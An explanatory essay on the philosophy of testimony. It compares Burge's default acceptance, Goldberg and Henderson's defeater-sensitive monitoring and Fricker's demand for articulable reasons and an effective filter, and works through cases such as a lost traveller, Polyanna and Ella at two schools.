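# Trusting information sources: articulable reasons or reliable monitoring

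## The question and the three main answers

The epistemology of testimony is the part of philosophy that studies how people come to know things, or to believe them with justification, on somebody else's word. Most of what people believe about history, medicine or their own date of birth reached them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with an easy case, in which a friend with a good record as a sports reporter says that your team won last night. Anyone can explain why such a friend deserves belief. The entry also includes a harder case, in which a traveller in a country she has never visited asks a man on the street the way to her hotel and believes him when he says it is three blocks down the road. She knows next to nothing about him, yet few people would say that she believes him without justification.

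Where does that justification come from? Perhaps she has reasons for trusting him that she could state if asked. Perhaps she has no such reasons, but was paying enough attention that she would have noticed if he had been drunk, joking or lost too. Or perhaps she needed neither, and it was enough that she understood what he said and had no reason to doubt it.

Philosophers use *testimony* for any claim that a source offers as true and that a recipient may believe on that basis, so the man's answer is testimony just as a sworn statement in court is. *Justification* is what separates a well-founded belief from a lucky guess. Most philosophers think knowledge requires it, but a justified belief can still be false. A *defeater* takes justification away. *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, by Graham, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself, as when the traveller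 has just walked those three blocks and passed only warehouses. An undercutting defeater counts against the source rather than the claim, as when she notices that the man is holding a tourist map upside down. The philosopher Tyler Burge uses *entitlement* for a right to hold a belief, whether or not the believer understands that right or can examine it. He contrasts it with justification in a narrower sense, which the believer can reach by reflection. In the wider sense defined above, a belief to which someone is entitled is also justified.

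### Justification without an argument

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to yield true beliefs. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. Goldman did not make the old assumption that a justified believer must be able to argue for the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce beliefs that nobody would call justified, while ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning produce beliefs that everybody would. Goldman proposed that the two groups differ in how often they produce errors. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has more justification than someone who glimpsed it far off, because distant glimpses are wrong more often.

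Goldman had to refine the idea for reasoning and memory, since flawless reasoning from false premises will still produce falsehoods. He required only that these processes yield truths when they start from truths, and that the beliefs they start from also be justified. He also admitted a difficulty he could not resolve. Only a type of process has a success rate, and one can describe the type as broadly or as narrowly as one likes. The traveller's belief came from *believing what people say*, but also from *believing what strangers on this street say about nearby hotels*, and those two types may have quite different success rates. The problem is especially serious for testimony, because its accuracy varies so much with the topic and the speaker.

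On Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. His example is someone who learned a fact from compelling evidence but has long since forgotten that evidence. They can no longer say what justifies the belief, but it remains justified. Philosophers who accept this verdict are externalists. They think a belief can be justified by something the believer cannot access by reflection. Internalists require the believer to have that access. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), goes further and requires the believer to be able to defend the belief.

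The labels don't have fixed meanings. Graham uses "internalist" for the view that understanding an assertion confers justification by its nature, regardless of how reliable assertions are. He treats access as a separate question, on which a reliabilist could take either side. The relevant question in the traveller's case is access.

### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Surveys of the subject usually divide philosophers another way, into reductionists and anti-reductionists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces these names to C. A. J. Coady in 1973. Reductionists follow David Hume, who held that we rely on reports only because we have observed that they usually fit the facts. On this view, justification from testimony reduces to justification from perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists follow Thomas Reid, who argued that trust would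 be weakest in children if it grew out of experience, but is plainly strongest in them. He concluded that we trust by nature, and his successors treat testimony as a basic source of justification alongside perception.

Modern reductionists require the recipient to have positive reasons for thinking the source reliable, and those reasons must not rest on testimony. The global version requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. This leads to a circle, because checking Alice's word usually means relying on Bill's, and checking Bill's means relying on Carly's or going back to Alice. The local version requires only evidence about this speaker on this occasion. The traveller's case remains an objection to it, since she has hardly any such evidence. Some local reductionists reply that the setting supplies more evidence than one might think, and people do know a fair amount about how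 pedestrians treat lost tourists.

The divide between reductionists and anti-reductionists does not match the divide between demanding reasons and settling for monitoring. Reductionism is a thesis about what justification from testimony consists of, whereas the dispute over monitoring concerns what the recipient must do or be able to say. Graham shows the difference by separating three things that "assessing a speaker" can mean: having independent reasons to think the speaker trustworthy, responding to defeaters one already has, and watching the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. An anti-reductionist has to reject the demand for independent reasons but already accepts that people should respond to their defeaters. They can also require watchfulness without contradiction, because looking out for reasons to doubt someone is different from having reasons to believe them.

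Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson hold this combination of views, which Fricker had already argued nobody could hold. She wrote that a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy is a "dispensation from epistemic activity", and a right that comes with a duty to keep a constant look-out doesn't excuse the hearer from any. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggests that the dispute may be mostly about who gets to use the name "anti-reductionist", and that seems right on the narrow question of monitoring. Fricker's own position is also hard to label. She defends a "local reductionist" position while agreeing that global reduction is hopeless, and Graham counts her among the opponents of strict reductionism because she does not require adults to have evidence free of all earlier testimony. The usual labels group Goldberg with Burge, though he agrees with Fricker that the recipient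 must monitor.

### Three answers to one case

**Default acceptance.** Under Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), people are entitled to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". The traveller understood the man and had no such reasons, so she is entitled to her belief whether or not she watched his face. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) cites a later passage in which Burge says that such contrary reasons, or defeaters, must be available to the person. On that reading, she loses her entitlement only through reasons she actually has, though the principle alone could also be read as removing it because of reasons she is unaware of.

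Burge bases the principle on the idea that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things equal, a guide to truth. As Graham (2016) explains in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Burge does require a reliable route to truth, but he measures reliability in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired their ability to understand speech. Suppose the traveller has wandered into a town where everyone misdirects tourists for fun. Her way of forming beliefs is no longer reliable there, but on Burge's view she is still entitled to believe what she is told, provided that her own faculties are working normally and nothing has alerted her to the deception. A reliabilist who measures success in the recipient's current surroundings would have to disagree.

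**Monitoring without reasons.** Goldberg and Henderson keep the default right but require the recipient to be sensitive to defeaters, so that she would respond to them if there were any. The traveller meets this condition if a slurred answer, or a finger pointing out to sea, would have made her hesitate. She need not have thought about any of this. In *Anti-Individualism*, a review of Goldberg's 2007 book of the same title, Adler reports that Goldberg models the process on memory, where an automatic and unconscious check for incoherence exposes false recollections. Such a check usually finds nothing, and the recipient begins to reflect consciously only when an incoming claim clashes with something she already believes. She does not have to be able to describe the check.

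**Monitoring with a defence.** Fricker also requires monitoring and allows it to be unconscious, but she wants the recipient to be able to defend the result, if only by saying that the man seemed all right and that they can tell about such things. She treats sincerity as the default for any speaker, but competence as the default only for matters on which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or the familiar objects in front of them. On other matters, the recipient needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The default of competence presumably covers directions to a hotel from someone who lives on the street, but probably not from a fellow tourist, so the traveller may need some ground for taking the man to be a local.

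Goldberg devised a character called Polyanna to show what is missing from default acceptance. In Herbert's retelling, she thinks the best of everyone, and it never occurs to her that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. When someone named Erika tells her something there is no reason to doubt, she believes it, but she would have believed it even if there had been excellent reason to doubt it. If Polyanna asks an honest man the way to the hotel, he directs her correctly, and she has no defeater, then on Herbert's reading of Burge she is entitled to her belief. Goldberg holds that she is unjustified, and that any adequate theory must count her as unjustified.

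Polyanna and the ordinary traveller hear the same man say the same words and form the same true belief. They differ only in what each would have done if something had been wrong, and the monitoring account makes justification depend on that difference. Fricker's condition also excludes a traveller who would have caught a liar but can't say why she trusted the man. When a friend at the hotel asks, she can't even say that he seemed fine and she is usually a good judge. Goldberg, unlike Fricker, can say that this traveller knows where her hotel is.

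The Polyanna case appeals to intuition, and a defender of Burge has a reply. Burge's entitlement requires that the recipient's faculties be working normally, and a disposition to believe people whatever the evidence is arguably a malfunction. But anyone who gives this reply accepts something very like the monitoring condition. Process reliabilism does not straightforwardly imply that Polyanna is at fault. If nearly everyone she meets is honest, believing everybody will mostly yield truths. A critic who wants to fault her for unreliability has to name the less honest surroundings in which her policy should be judged, or show that a watchful recipient would do better in her actual surroundings.

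### Reasons for trusting and reasons a source gives

Suppose the man had added, "You can see the sign from the corner." He would have given the traveller a reason to believe his claim. Her reasons for trusting *him* are different: he answered without hesitating, he was carrying groceries and so probably lives nearby, and he had nothing to gain by misleading her. People easily confuse the two kinds of reason because both can answer the question "why do you believe that?" Speakers normally don't give their evidence unless someone challenges them, as Adler observes, and a recipient who accepts a claim without hearing the evidence is expressing trust in the speaker. The reasons account therefore doesn't require sources to explain their evidence. A patient may have excellent reasons to trust a doctor whose explanation she can't follow, and a quack's fluent explanation is not by itself a reason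 to trust him.

Fricker makes the distinction exact. A recipient who learns that P from testimony relies on two premises, that the source asserted P and that the source is trustworthy about it. She must be able to know the second premise without already knowing P. "If he said it, it is true" fails this test, because someone who has already found the hotel can know it without learning anything about the man. Fricker defines trustworthiness by two facts about the source. The source must be sincere in asserting P, and must be competent, meaning that if the source were sincerely to assert P, then P would be the case.

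When a dependable friend reports a flying saucer, Fricker would have the recipient weigh the improbability of the story against the friend's prior trustworthiness, without judging the friend less trustworthy because of the story. The coherence check that Goldberg describes doesn't separate the two, since it reacts to any clash between a claim and what the recipient already believes. A recipient with only that check could reject many false claims and still be unable to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one when both say something plausible.

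The recipient can also be a program that reads documents and answers questions from them. Such a program accepts some claims and rejects others, at least in the sense that it answers as though they were true or false. Goldman defines a process as a functional operation that turns inputs into outputs, and a program has one of those, with a measurable error rate. (Goldman's outputs are beliefs, and whether a program has any is a separate dispute.) Sensitivity to defeaters also carries over, because it is a matter of what the recipient would do. Fricker's conditions are harder to transfer. She requires the recipient to understand what an assertion is and how a speaker can come to utter a false one. She also refuses to count as testimony what someone learns by treating speakers as barometers, working out which sounds go with which facts without regarding the speakers as agents. A program that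 had only learned which kinds of text tend to be accurate might be treating speakers this way, even if it did so very well.

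## What reliable monitoring requires

Most monitoring goes unnoticed, even by the person doing it. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker asks recipients to stay ready to use relevant background knowledge and pick up tell-tale signs, but not to vet every speaker as a security service would. She states this as a conditional about the recipient: "if there were signs of untrustworthiness, she would register them, and respond appropriately". A traveller fails this condition if she is looking at her phone and misses the drink on a speaker's breath, or if she smells it and believes him anyway. But if the speaker is a polished liar who gives no sign of lying, she can meet the condition and still believe a falsehood.

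Grodniewicz's *Effective filtering* quotes Goldberg's 2007 version, which sets two conditions. The recipient must have no undefeated good reason against accepting the claim, whether "doxastic, factual, or normative", and must accept it through a process with "counterfactual sensitivity" to defeaters. A doxastic reason is something the recipient already believes, such as that the man dislikes tourists. A factual reason is a fact they may not know, such as that he does dislike them. A normative reason is one they ought to have had, for example because the guidebook in their bag warns about this street.

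The two clauses exclude different people. Polyanna, who would believe anybody, fails the sensitivity clause even when nothing is wrong. A watchful traveller who meets the polished liar satisfies that clause but presumably fails the other, because the fact that he is lying is a good reason not to believe him, whether or not she could have discovered it. So on Goldberg's version the recipient needs both a working process and some luck with her surroundings. Goldberg doesn't think she has to search for trouble, though. She only has to be on the lookout for it, much as a driver can be ready to brake for a deer without scanning the hedges for one.

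### Monitoring as evidence and monitoring as a guard

Fricker argued that recipients need reasons to trust speakers because they need to monitor them. Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, accept that monitoring matters but deny that this favours reductionism. They reject the demand for positive reasons, which differs from a requirement to monitor. The monitoring requirement concerns how the recipient would respond in circumstances that may never arise, so someone can satisfy it without collecting evidence about the speaker beforehand. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, describes the capacity Goldberg and Henderson have in mind as innate, and says it filters everything people hear and alerts them to clear signs of deception or incoherence.

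A defender of Fricker might answer that the silence of a good smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire. Anyone who monitors well and notices nothing would then have a reason to trust, and the distinction between having reasons and monitoring reliably would seem to disappear. But the alarm protects a sleeping baby, who can't cite its silence as evidence, just as well as it protects a householder who knows that it works and can. Fricker treats monitoring as a way of collecting evidence about the speaker, whereas Goldberg and Henderson need it only as a guard. The smoke-alarm reply therefore shows that people who monitor usually have a reason available, but not that their justification depends on it.

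Fricker (2006), in *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony*, replied to Goldberg and Henderson in the same issue of the journal. The label "anti-reductionist" seems to have mattered less to her later. In *Unreliable Testimony*, she declines to argue over whether it still applies to a theory with an unconscious filter, and insists only that the theory must include an effective filter at the recipient's end.

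### Inputs, checks and outputs

Fricker's later paper gives more weight to background knowledge than to demeanour, such as tone of voice, fidgeting or hesitation. A discriminating recipient considers how honest such people usually are on the topic, whether this speaker has lied before and, most important in her view, whether the speaker's likely purpose gives them a motive to lie. Incompetence is harder to detect from someone's manner than dishonesty, so recipients rely on visible signs of competence. They believe the man at the garage about their car because he is wearing oily overalls and holding a spanner. This works only where such signs usually accompany competence, and Fricker admits that trusting doctors would be a poor strategy if medical schools turned out money-grabbing incompetents.

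These are all facts about the source, but monitoring can also use the claim itself. Grodniewicz separates the source filter, which philosophers usually discuss, from a content filter that psychologists of language call *validation*. Validation compares a claim with knowledge that is already active or easy to retrieve, which catches statements such as "soft soap is edible" or a story in which a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. He cites work by Weil and colleagues suggesting that people check a claim for consistency before they consider the credibility of its source. If so, a plausible claim from a bad source easily passes the content check and may already be in memory before the recipient considers who made it.

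Goldberg's coherence check belongs with the content filter. According to Adler, Goldberg thinks some such automatic process must exist because an agent has to ignore countless irrelevant facts without first judging each one irrelevant, and conscious review could never keep up. This difficulty is known as the frame problem. When the check finds a conflict, the recipient may reject the new claim or give up the older belief. A traveller who hears that her hotel closed last year might reasonably conclude that her guidebook is out of date.

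Graham describes a broader filter that responds to track records and manner of presentation as well as to coherence. He also explains differently why filtering matters. In his view, the capacity to comprehend and filter has the function of forming true beliefs reliably, and when it functions normally, the recipient has some entitlement to the beliefs it produces. A filter, like a heart, can function normally even where it fails to achieve its purpose, so a recipient who filters properly among expert liars still has this entitlement. Graham calls the entitlement partial, meaning that it may be too little to justify the belief without further support.

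*Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes a psychological hypothesis, not a theory of justification. People depend heavily on communication, and the hypothesis is that a suite of cognitive mechanisms keeps it advantageous despite the risk of accidental and deliberate misinformation. Some of these mechanisms may draw on the abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation, such as moral evaluation and alertness to cheating. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not follow that a recipient needs vigilance to know anything. Herbert draws an analogy with the odd faces people tend to pull when they open a tight jar, which nobody thinks are necessary for opening it.

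Herbert sorts these proposals by what information the monitoring uses. *World-directed* processes use information from the recipient's surroundings, including the speaker's voice and posture. *Self-directed* processes use only what is already in the recipient's mind, as when she notices that a claim conflicts with something she believes. Strong monitoring, which Herbert attributes to Fricker, Graham, and Sperber and colleagues, uses both. Weak monitoring, which he attributes to Goldberg, uses only self-directed processes. That seems fair to the mechanism Goldberg offers, but less fair to the condition he wants it to satisfy. Adler reads Goldberg as requiring something like an ability to recognise the signs of an untrustworthy speaker, and some of those signs are in the speaker's face. A traveller who checks what the man says against her own beliefs, but never registers how he says it, will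 miss every defeater of that kind. Weak monitoring is therefore probably too weak to satisfy Goldberg's second clause, unless her ordinary perception happens to supply the missing facts.

Monitoring can lead the recipient to believe a claim partially, instead of judging it true or false. Fricker counts this partial belief as enough to avoid gullibility. It also takes little effort, because the recipient only has to recognise that the speaker might be lying, without working out whether they are.

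### The effective filter

Fricker's later paper sets a condition on how good the monitoring has to be, which she calls EFFECTIVE FILTER. She states it for knowledge, but she expects a process that meets it to produce justified beliefs as well. She starts from the common thought that knowledge can't be a matter of luck. One way to make this precise is to say that a true belief isn't knowledge if the believer might easily have formed a similar but false belief by the same method. "Might easily" has its everyday sense, as when an opera-goer who reaches her seat just as the doors close might easily have missed the first act.

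Applying this to testimony takes three steps. The first is to identify the method, which Fricker takes to be the internal process by which the recipient, once she has understood a claim, comes to accept it or not. She treats understanding the claim as a separate ability. She assumes for simplicity that each person has one such method, but allows that somebody could have a wary mode and an unwary one. The second step is to identify the *testimonial environment*, the range of claims that the recipient might easily have met on the occasion, from this speaker or from others. The third is to pick out the false claims in that range, including honest mistakes as well as lies. The recipient satisfies EFFECTIVE FILTER if her method would block belief in all of them.

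The condition is easy to write down. Let *F* be the set of false claims that she might easily meet, and *A* the set of claims that she would accept if she met them. Then she has an effective filter exactly when *A* and *F* have no member in common:

A ∩ F = ∅

There are two ways to bring this condition about, and Fricker recommends both. Training can make recipients more discriminating, which removes false claims from *A*. Penalties for false testimony, from the disappointment of friends to prosecution for perjury, can make false claims rarer, which removes them from *F*. If *F* is already empty, even *blind trust*, the policy of believing whatever anyone says, satisfies the condition.

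Believing nothing also meets this condition, because then *A* is empty. Fricker therefore adds that a good filter should also let through a reasonable share of the testimony that comes from people who know. Patrizio imagines Randy, who forms a single belief and gets it right, and Pete, who forms a hundred and gets ninety-nine right. Randy is more reliable, and a test that counts only the falsehoods people accept would rank him higher, but Patrizio thinks Pete has the better policy, and that seems right.

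EFFECTIVE FILTER is also far stricter than the 1994 conditional. It requires the recipient to block all nearby falsehoods, without allowing even a small proportion of errors. A perfect liar at the next desk can therefore prevent her from gaining knowledge from honest colleagues whom she rightly believes, though a perfect liar on another continent would not. The 1994 conditional, like Goldberg's second clause, required only that she respond to signs or defeaters. Practised liars may give no signs, and Fricker concludes that sensitivity to defeaters falls far short of an effective filter in many environments.

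### Frequency, safety and sensitivity

When philosophers call a way of forming beliefs reliable, they may mean any of three things. Goldman's theory of justification uses a *frequency*, the share of the resulting beliefs that are true. *Safety*, associated with Ernest Sosa, requires that the believer could not easily have gone wrong using the same method. EFFECTIVE FILTER is a safety condition. *Sensitivity*, which goes back to Robert Nozick, requires that the believer would not have believed the claim by that method if it had been false.

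Adler describes a case in which frequency, sensitivity and safety give different results, although he introduces it for another purpose. Marcia sees fresh sunflowers in Mary's window, as she regularly does, and believes that they are fresh. If Mary had been unable to get fresh ones, she would have put out perfect fakes, and Marcia would have believed the same thing. Suppose Mary uses fakes two days a year. Marcia is then right more than 99 per cent of the time, so her belief does very well on frequency. It is never sensitive, because she would still believe the flowers were fresh if they were not. Whether it is safe depends on the day. Marcia could easily have been wrong if Mary bought the last bunch in town, but not if the florist had plenty.

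The case carries over to testimony if Mary tells Marcia every morning that the flowers are fresh, and lies flawlessly on the two bad days. It also shows that Goldberg's "counterfactual sensitivity", which is sensitivity to defeaters, differs from Nozick's sensitivity to the falsity of the claim. Marcia might be very alert to defeaters, such as a plastic sheen or a nervous laugh, and still be insensitive in Nozick's sense, because Mary's fakes and lies show no such signs.

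Adler himself is warning against tests of this kind. If Marcia fails to know on an ordinary day merely because things could have gone otherwise, then much of what people learn from experience may not count as knowledge either, since they usually rely on regularities that could have broken. That seems a strong objection to requiring sensitivity. Safety does better because it considers only what could easily have gone otherwise, but someone then has to specify what that includes.

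### Ella at two schools

Fricker's main illustration is a teenager called Ella. Her friends value honesty over tact and rarely lie. When one of them does, the liar shows inexperience and guilt, and Ella, who is observant, notices. Then she moves to another part of the country. At her new school, many pupils lie regularly and skilfully for their own ends. Ella is as observant as ever, but she can no longer tell when someone is lying to her.

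Her method is the same, but the false claims around her have changed. Suppose an honest new classmate tells her that Friday's exam has moved to Monday. She believes him, and he is right. Her belief would have been knowledge at her old school, but here it fails Fricker's test, because another pupil might easily have told her something false about the exam, and she would have believed that too. Yet it is still true of her, as the conditional from 1994 requires, that if there were signs of untrustworthiness, she would register them. If monitoring means responding to signs, she monitors as well as she did before, but she no longer has an effective filter.

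Ella could be warned that her school is full of liars without becoming any better at spotting them. Fricker gives a parallel case of a birdwatcher who can recognise robins at home, then goes on holiday to a place that also has "bobbins", an invented species that looks almost the same. Learning that bobbins exist doesn't enable the birdwatcher to tell the two apart. Fricker notes, however, that people can at least learn when they are bad at detecting lies and withhold belief accordingly, which is enough to avoid unreliable beliefs. If Ella did this, she would satisfy the condition again, but she would have to disregard her honest classmates along with the dishonest ones.

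The example also shows what is wrong with blind trust even where it works. Fricker imagines a blind truster with a guardian angel who intervenes whenever somebody offers her a falsehood. The angel makes her perfectly reliable, but anyone could dupe her if it left. Fricker calls a method *robustly* reliable if it would be reliable across a good range of environments, and a method becomes more robust as its reliability depends more on the recipient's own filter. Ella's method is somewhat robust, since she, unlike Polyanna, would cope in any school whose liars were as clumsy as her old friends.

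### How finely to divide methods and environments

The two schools are distinct environments, but the boundaries are less clear in other cases. The *generality problem*, which Goldman left unresolved, is the problem of how broadly to describe a belief-forming process. It arises here in more than one place.

Whether a method counts as reliable depends first on how we describe it. Fricker imagines a mechanic who tells his customer only truths about her car but is wildly wrong about driving directions. The customer would believe him on either subject, and today she asks about the engine. If her method is "believing what people say", and any belief from testimony counts as relevantly similar, she might easily have got a false belief from him, so she doesn't know what is wrong with her car. She does know if her method is "believing this mechanic about cars". Fricker prefers the broad description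 but admits that other choices would change the results. The narrowest description, "learning something from a person who knows it", makes the method infallible, and Fricker dismisses it as a trick.

The broad description is defensible because the customer would believe the mechanic about anything, so it would be wrong to describe her method as limited to cars. The narrower description would be accurate if she had caught him giving wrong directions and now consulted him only about engines. We can use psychology to decide which description fits her, but not to decide which other beliefs count as relevantly similar to this one.

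It can't fix the boundaries of the environment either. Grodniewicz imagines Ella taking part in a study of lie detection. By Fricker's standard, the experiment should reproduce her old school if it takes place before her move, and her new school if it takes place some months afterwards, once her skills have begun to adjust. But every pupil at either school listens to a slightly different set of people, if only because nobody is their own informant, so perhaps each pupil has their own testimonial environment. No experiment could reproduce all of these, and Grodniewicz complains that Fricker has made it practically impossible for evidence to show that people filter badly.

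He is right that "effective" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the range of claims. But the same is true of any statement of reliability. When we say human eyesight is reliable, for example, we don't mean in fog. Researchers should specify the range in advance, coarsely enough that several people share it, and limit their conclusion to that range. Fricker moves in this direction when she replaces the general question of whether people filter effectively with separate questions about particular societies and settings, but she can't redefine the environment after each disappointing result.

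Whether a recipient is reliable also depends on what counts as part of the recipient. Short-sighted people who always wear glasses see reliably, and it would be perverse to assess their eyesight without them. Fricker accepts this and allows that a lie detector someone always carried might also count as part of their method. Goldberg goes further in the case of young children, who can hardly filter anything by themselves. In his view, a child's method includes the adults who keep unreliable informants away and correct what the child repeats. He later proposed including the speaker too. Fricker says she is not yet convinced. Counting the protectors as part of the method does blur a useful distinction, because one can no longer say that a well-protected child and a discerning adult are reliable for different reasons.

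### Cyril, Maud and the approved list

After working out what an effective filter would be, Fricker doubts whether knowledge needs one. In her central case, Maud has always been honest with her husband Cyril but has recently begun an affair. When she comes home late, she says she was working at the office. This is usually true, but occasionally she was with her lover. She lies well, and Cyril has no reason to suspect anything. The question is whether he knows where she has been on an evening when she really was at work.

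The safety test implies that Maud's listener doesn't know what she told him, since she might easily have lied and he would have believed her. Fricker's intuition is that he does know. His years of evidence of Maud's honesty satisfy even a demanding reasons account, and he believes a truth because somebody who knew it told him. Fricker compares him to a customer who was lucky to get his medicine but still got it, because he unknowingly came on the day the chemist closes late.

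She then separates cases that all fail the safety test:

- A speaker who has no knowledge of the matter happens to be right about it. Fricker is least inclined to say that the recipient learns anything here, because the speaker had no knowledge to pass on.
- A speaker correctly says where Marston Street is, but would have given a confident wrong answer about another street that the recipient might easily have asked about. Fricker thinks that the recipient knows where Marston Street is.
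- A recipient happens to ask the only reliable informant in a place full of unreliable ones. Here Fricker is most inclined to grant knowledge.

Goldberg disagrees with Fricker about the lone reliable informant. In his version, as Adler describes it, someone in a room full of liars happens to approach the one honest person, and Goldberg denies that the listener gains knowledge. Adler doesn't endorse Fricker's view, but he suggests one could argue for it on the grounds that trust is placed in a particular person, so if that person deserves it, the surrounding liars may not matter. Because these verdicts conflict, the cases are weak evidence for any precise condition. Fricker herself says that intuitions about knowledge are unstable and depend on context.

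Her repair, *Approved-List Reliabilism*, uses reliability instead to explain which methods can yield knowledge. People have an informal list of ways of coming to know things, which includes perception, memory and hearing from someone who knows, and excludes wishful thinking and reading tea leaves. A method gets onto the list because people take it to be reliable across the environments they are used to. It then yields knowledge whenever it operates normally and produces a true belief, even in unusually bad surroundings. On this view, Cyril knows where Maud was, and a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of convincing barn façades knows that it is a barn, although most philosophers since Goldman have denied the latter.

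The repair has two problems. Whether a method is on the list depends on how reliable people believe it is, so a community that trusted tea leaves would presumably have tea leaves on its list. Fricker accepts that she may have described how people attribute knowledge rather than what knowledge is. The word "freakishly" also leaves the generality problem unsolved. Fricker says that if the façades are a permanent feature of the place where the driver grew up, the driver can't recognise barns by sight at all. By the same reasoning, Ella might gain knowledge from an honest classmate in her first week at the new school but not a year later, if she hasn't adapted by then, and the theory doesn't specify when this changes.

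Even with the approved list, Cyril must still accept Maud's word responsibly. Fricker leaves open whether that takes positive reasons or only a readiness to respond to defeaters, and she wonders whether even that readiness is too much to require. It seems harsh to say that someone never learns anything from a truthful and competent speaker just because they would have missed a warning sign if there had been one, and if such a person does learn, then Polyanna knows where her hotel is.

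## The case for requiring reasons

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker held that a person knows something only if they can defend believing it. By that standard, Polyanna doesn't know where her hotel is, because her only defence is that someone told her. On the default-acceptance account, that defence is enough as long as she has no grounds for doubt. Fricker thinks she also needs some reason to think that this person was worth believing. However, anyone who follows Fricker's later doubts through may conclude that Polyanna does know where her hotel is.

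### Fricker's local reductionism

Her opponents argue that the second part can't be necessary. People learn a great deal from testimony, but they usually cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy. If learning from testimony required such confirmation, they would learn very little from it. Her opponents conclude that people must have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy. Fricker finds the main claims of this argument in the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy as well as in Coady.

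Fricker accepts that people learn from testimony and holds that they can confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. She thinks this sounds implausible only because people confuse two tasks. One is the global task of confirming that testimony in general is reliable, which she agrees is hopeless, since infants acquire their language and their picture of the world by trusting what adults tell them. The other is finding evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance, which she thinks ordinary people do all the time. Her *local reductionism* is the claim that they can do the second without the first. She grants that sometimes a hearer has no such evidence, and in those cases she and her opponents disagree about whether the hearer may believe the speaker.

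The evidence has to be independent only of that speaker's own word, so the traveller may use what parents, teachers and guidebooks have told her about people. This makes Fricker's condition much easier to satisfy than a strict reductionist's, but also less of a reduction, because the evidence for trusting one person usually comes partly from trusting others. Graham raises this objection to Fricker in *Deception detection research* and adds that such reasons may not always be strong enough.

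Fricker argues that the fact that most people tell the truth is not enough reason to trust a speaker. Her reason is that if a significant share of Fs are not G, then being an F is not by itself a good ground for concluding that something is G. She adds in a footnote that if virtually all assertions were true, this might support a general right to trust, but she thinks they obviously aren't. Her case against default acceptance therefore depends partly on how common false testimony is. Graham thinks she exaggerates how often people lie, but honest speakers also say false things by mistake.

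### Trustworthiness for a single utterance

Fricker looks for the least that a recipient has to know about a speaker, which is the weakest fact that, together with the speaker's having asserted P, implies P. Her first candidate is that if the speaker were to assert P on this occasion, P would be the case. Her second is that the assertion would be sincere and the belief behind it true, which might explain why the first holds. Both require slightly too much. The traveller may know that a man lies to most tourists and still be able to tell from his voice that he isn't lying now. She doesn't need to know that he would have been sincere however he had come to say it. Fricker's final definition is sincerity plus competence, and its sincerity condition therefore applies only to the utterance actually made.

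She still defines a speaker as competent about P if P would be true were the speaker to sincerely assert it, because competence has to be a fact about the speaker, which a recipient couldn't work out merely from already knowing P. Fricker admits that the definition doesn't quite achieve this. If P is a necessary truth, everybody counts as competent about it. Someone who guesses that 8,191 is prime is competent about it, since it would have been prime whoever said so. The same may be true of stable facts such as a hotel's address, which wouldn't have changed if the man had been guessing. Fricker therefore also restricts how the recipient may come to know that the speaker is competent.

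Fricker's sincerity requirement raises a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Jennifer Lackey in which a creationist teacher, Stella, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the textbooks but doesn't believe them. Her pupils seem to learn a fact about evolution from her, yet by Fricker's definition she is untrustworthy about it because she is insincere. Fricker sets aside freak cases, such as a would-be liar who accidentally tells the truth, but a teacher who follows the syllabus is hardly that unusual.

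Fricker's default positions in favour of sincerity and everyday competence are rules for assessing the speaker, so the recipient still has to assess him. She may use them only if she has stayed alert for signs of insincerity or incompetence, which is why Fricker counts the resulting assessment as based on evidence. When the traveller says that the man seemed perfectly normal, she is reporting that she was paying attention and noticed nothing wrong.

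The defaults also depend on how people happen to behave. Fricker considers the opposing view that the defaults are built into the idea of attributing beliefs and intentions, so that speakers must turn out to be mostly sincere and mostly right. She replies that any such guarantee would apply only to an ideal interpreter with all the evidence, and would ensure only a low level of sincerity and accuracy, since a language can survive a good deal of lying. In a community where seeming honest was a poor guide to being honest, the default in favour of sincerity would lapse, and people would learn much less from one another.

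### How much the recipient must be able to say

An *articulable reason* is a consideration in favour of trusting a source that the recipient can state when asked. The fullest answer names the cues, such as that the speaker answered at once, pointed without hesitating, or was carrying groceries. Nobody in this debate requires that much. Fricker expects much of the processing to be unconscious and irretrievable, so asking for the details would be "demanding the impossible". A recipient who does name cues may also name some that played no part in her judgement.

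A hearer may instead cite the speaker's track record. Fricker accepts past accuracy as evidence of competence but doesn't think it is the best evidence. Someone who understands why a speaker is saying something will predict the speaker's accuracy better than someone who only extrapolates from the past. Bertrand Russell's example of the risk in extrapolating is a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day, but he wrings its neck instead.

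The traveller has no history with the man and may be unable to name a single cue. The least Fricker will accept as a defence of her judgement is that "she can tell" about that kind of thing, even though she doesn't know how. A wine taster who can name the grape but can't explain how is in a similar position. Saying "I can tell" isn't enough, since Polyanna could say it too. Fricker requires the recipient to *know* that she has the ability, and it is hard to see how she could know this without evidence of how her earlier judgements turned out. The defence then rests on her own track record instead of the speaker's. It also fails if she has no such ability, and Graham concludes from experiments on lie detection that people can't reliably judge honesty from a speaker's manner.

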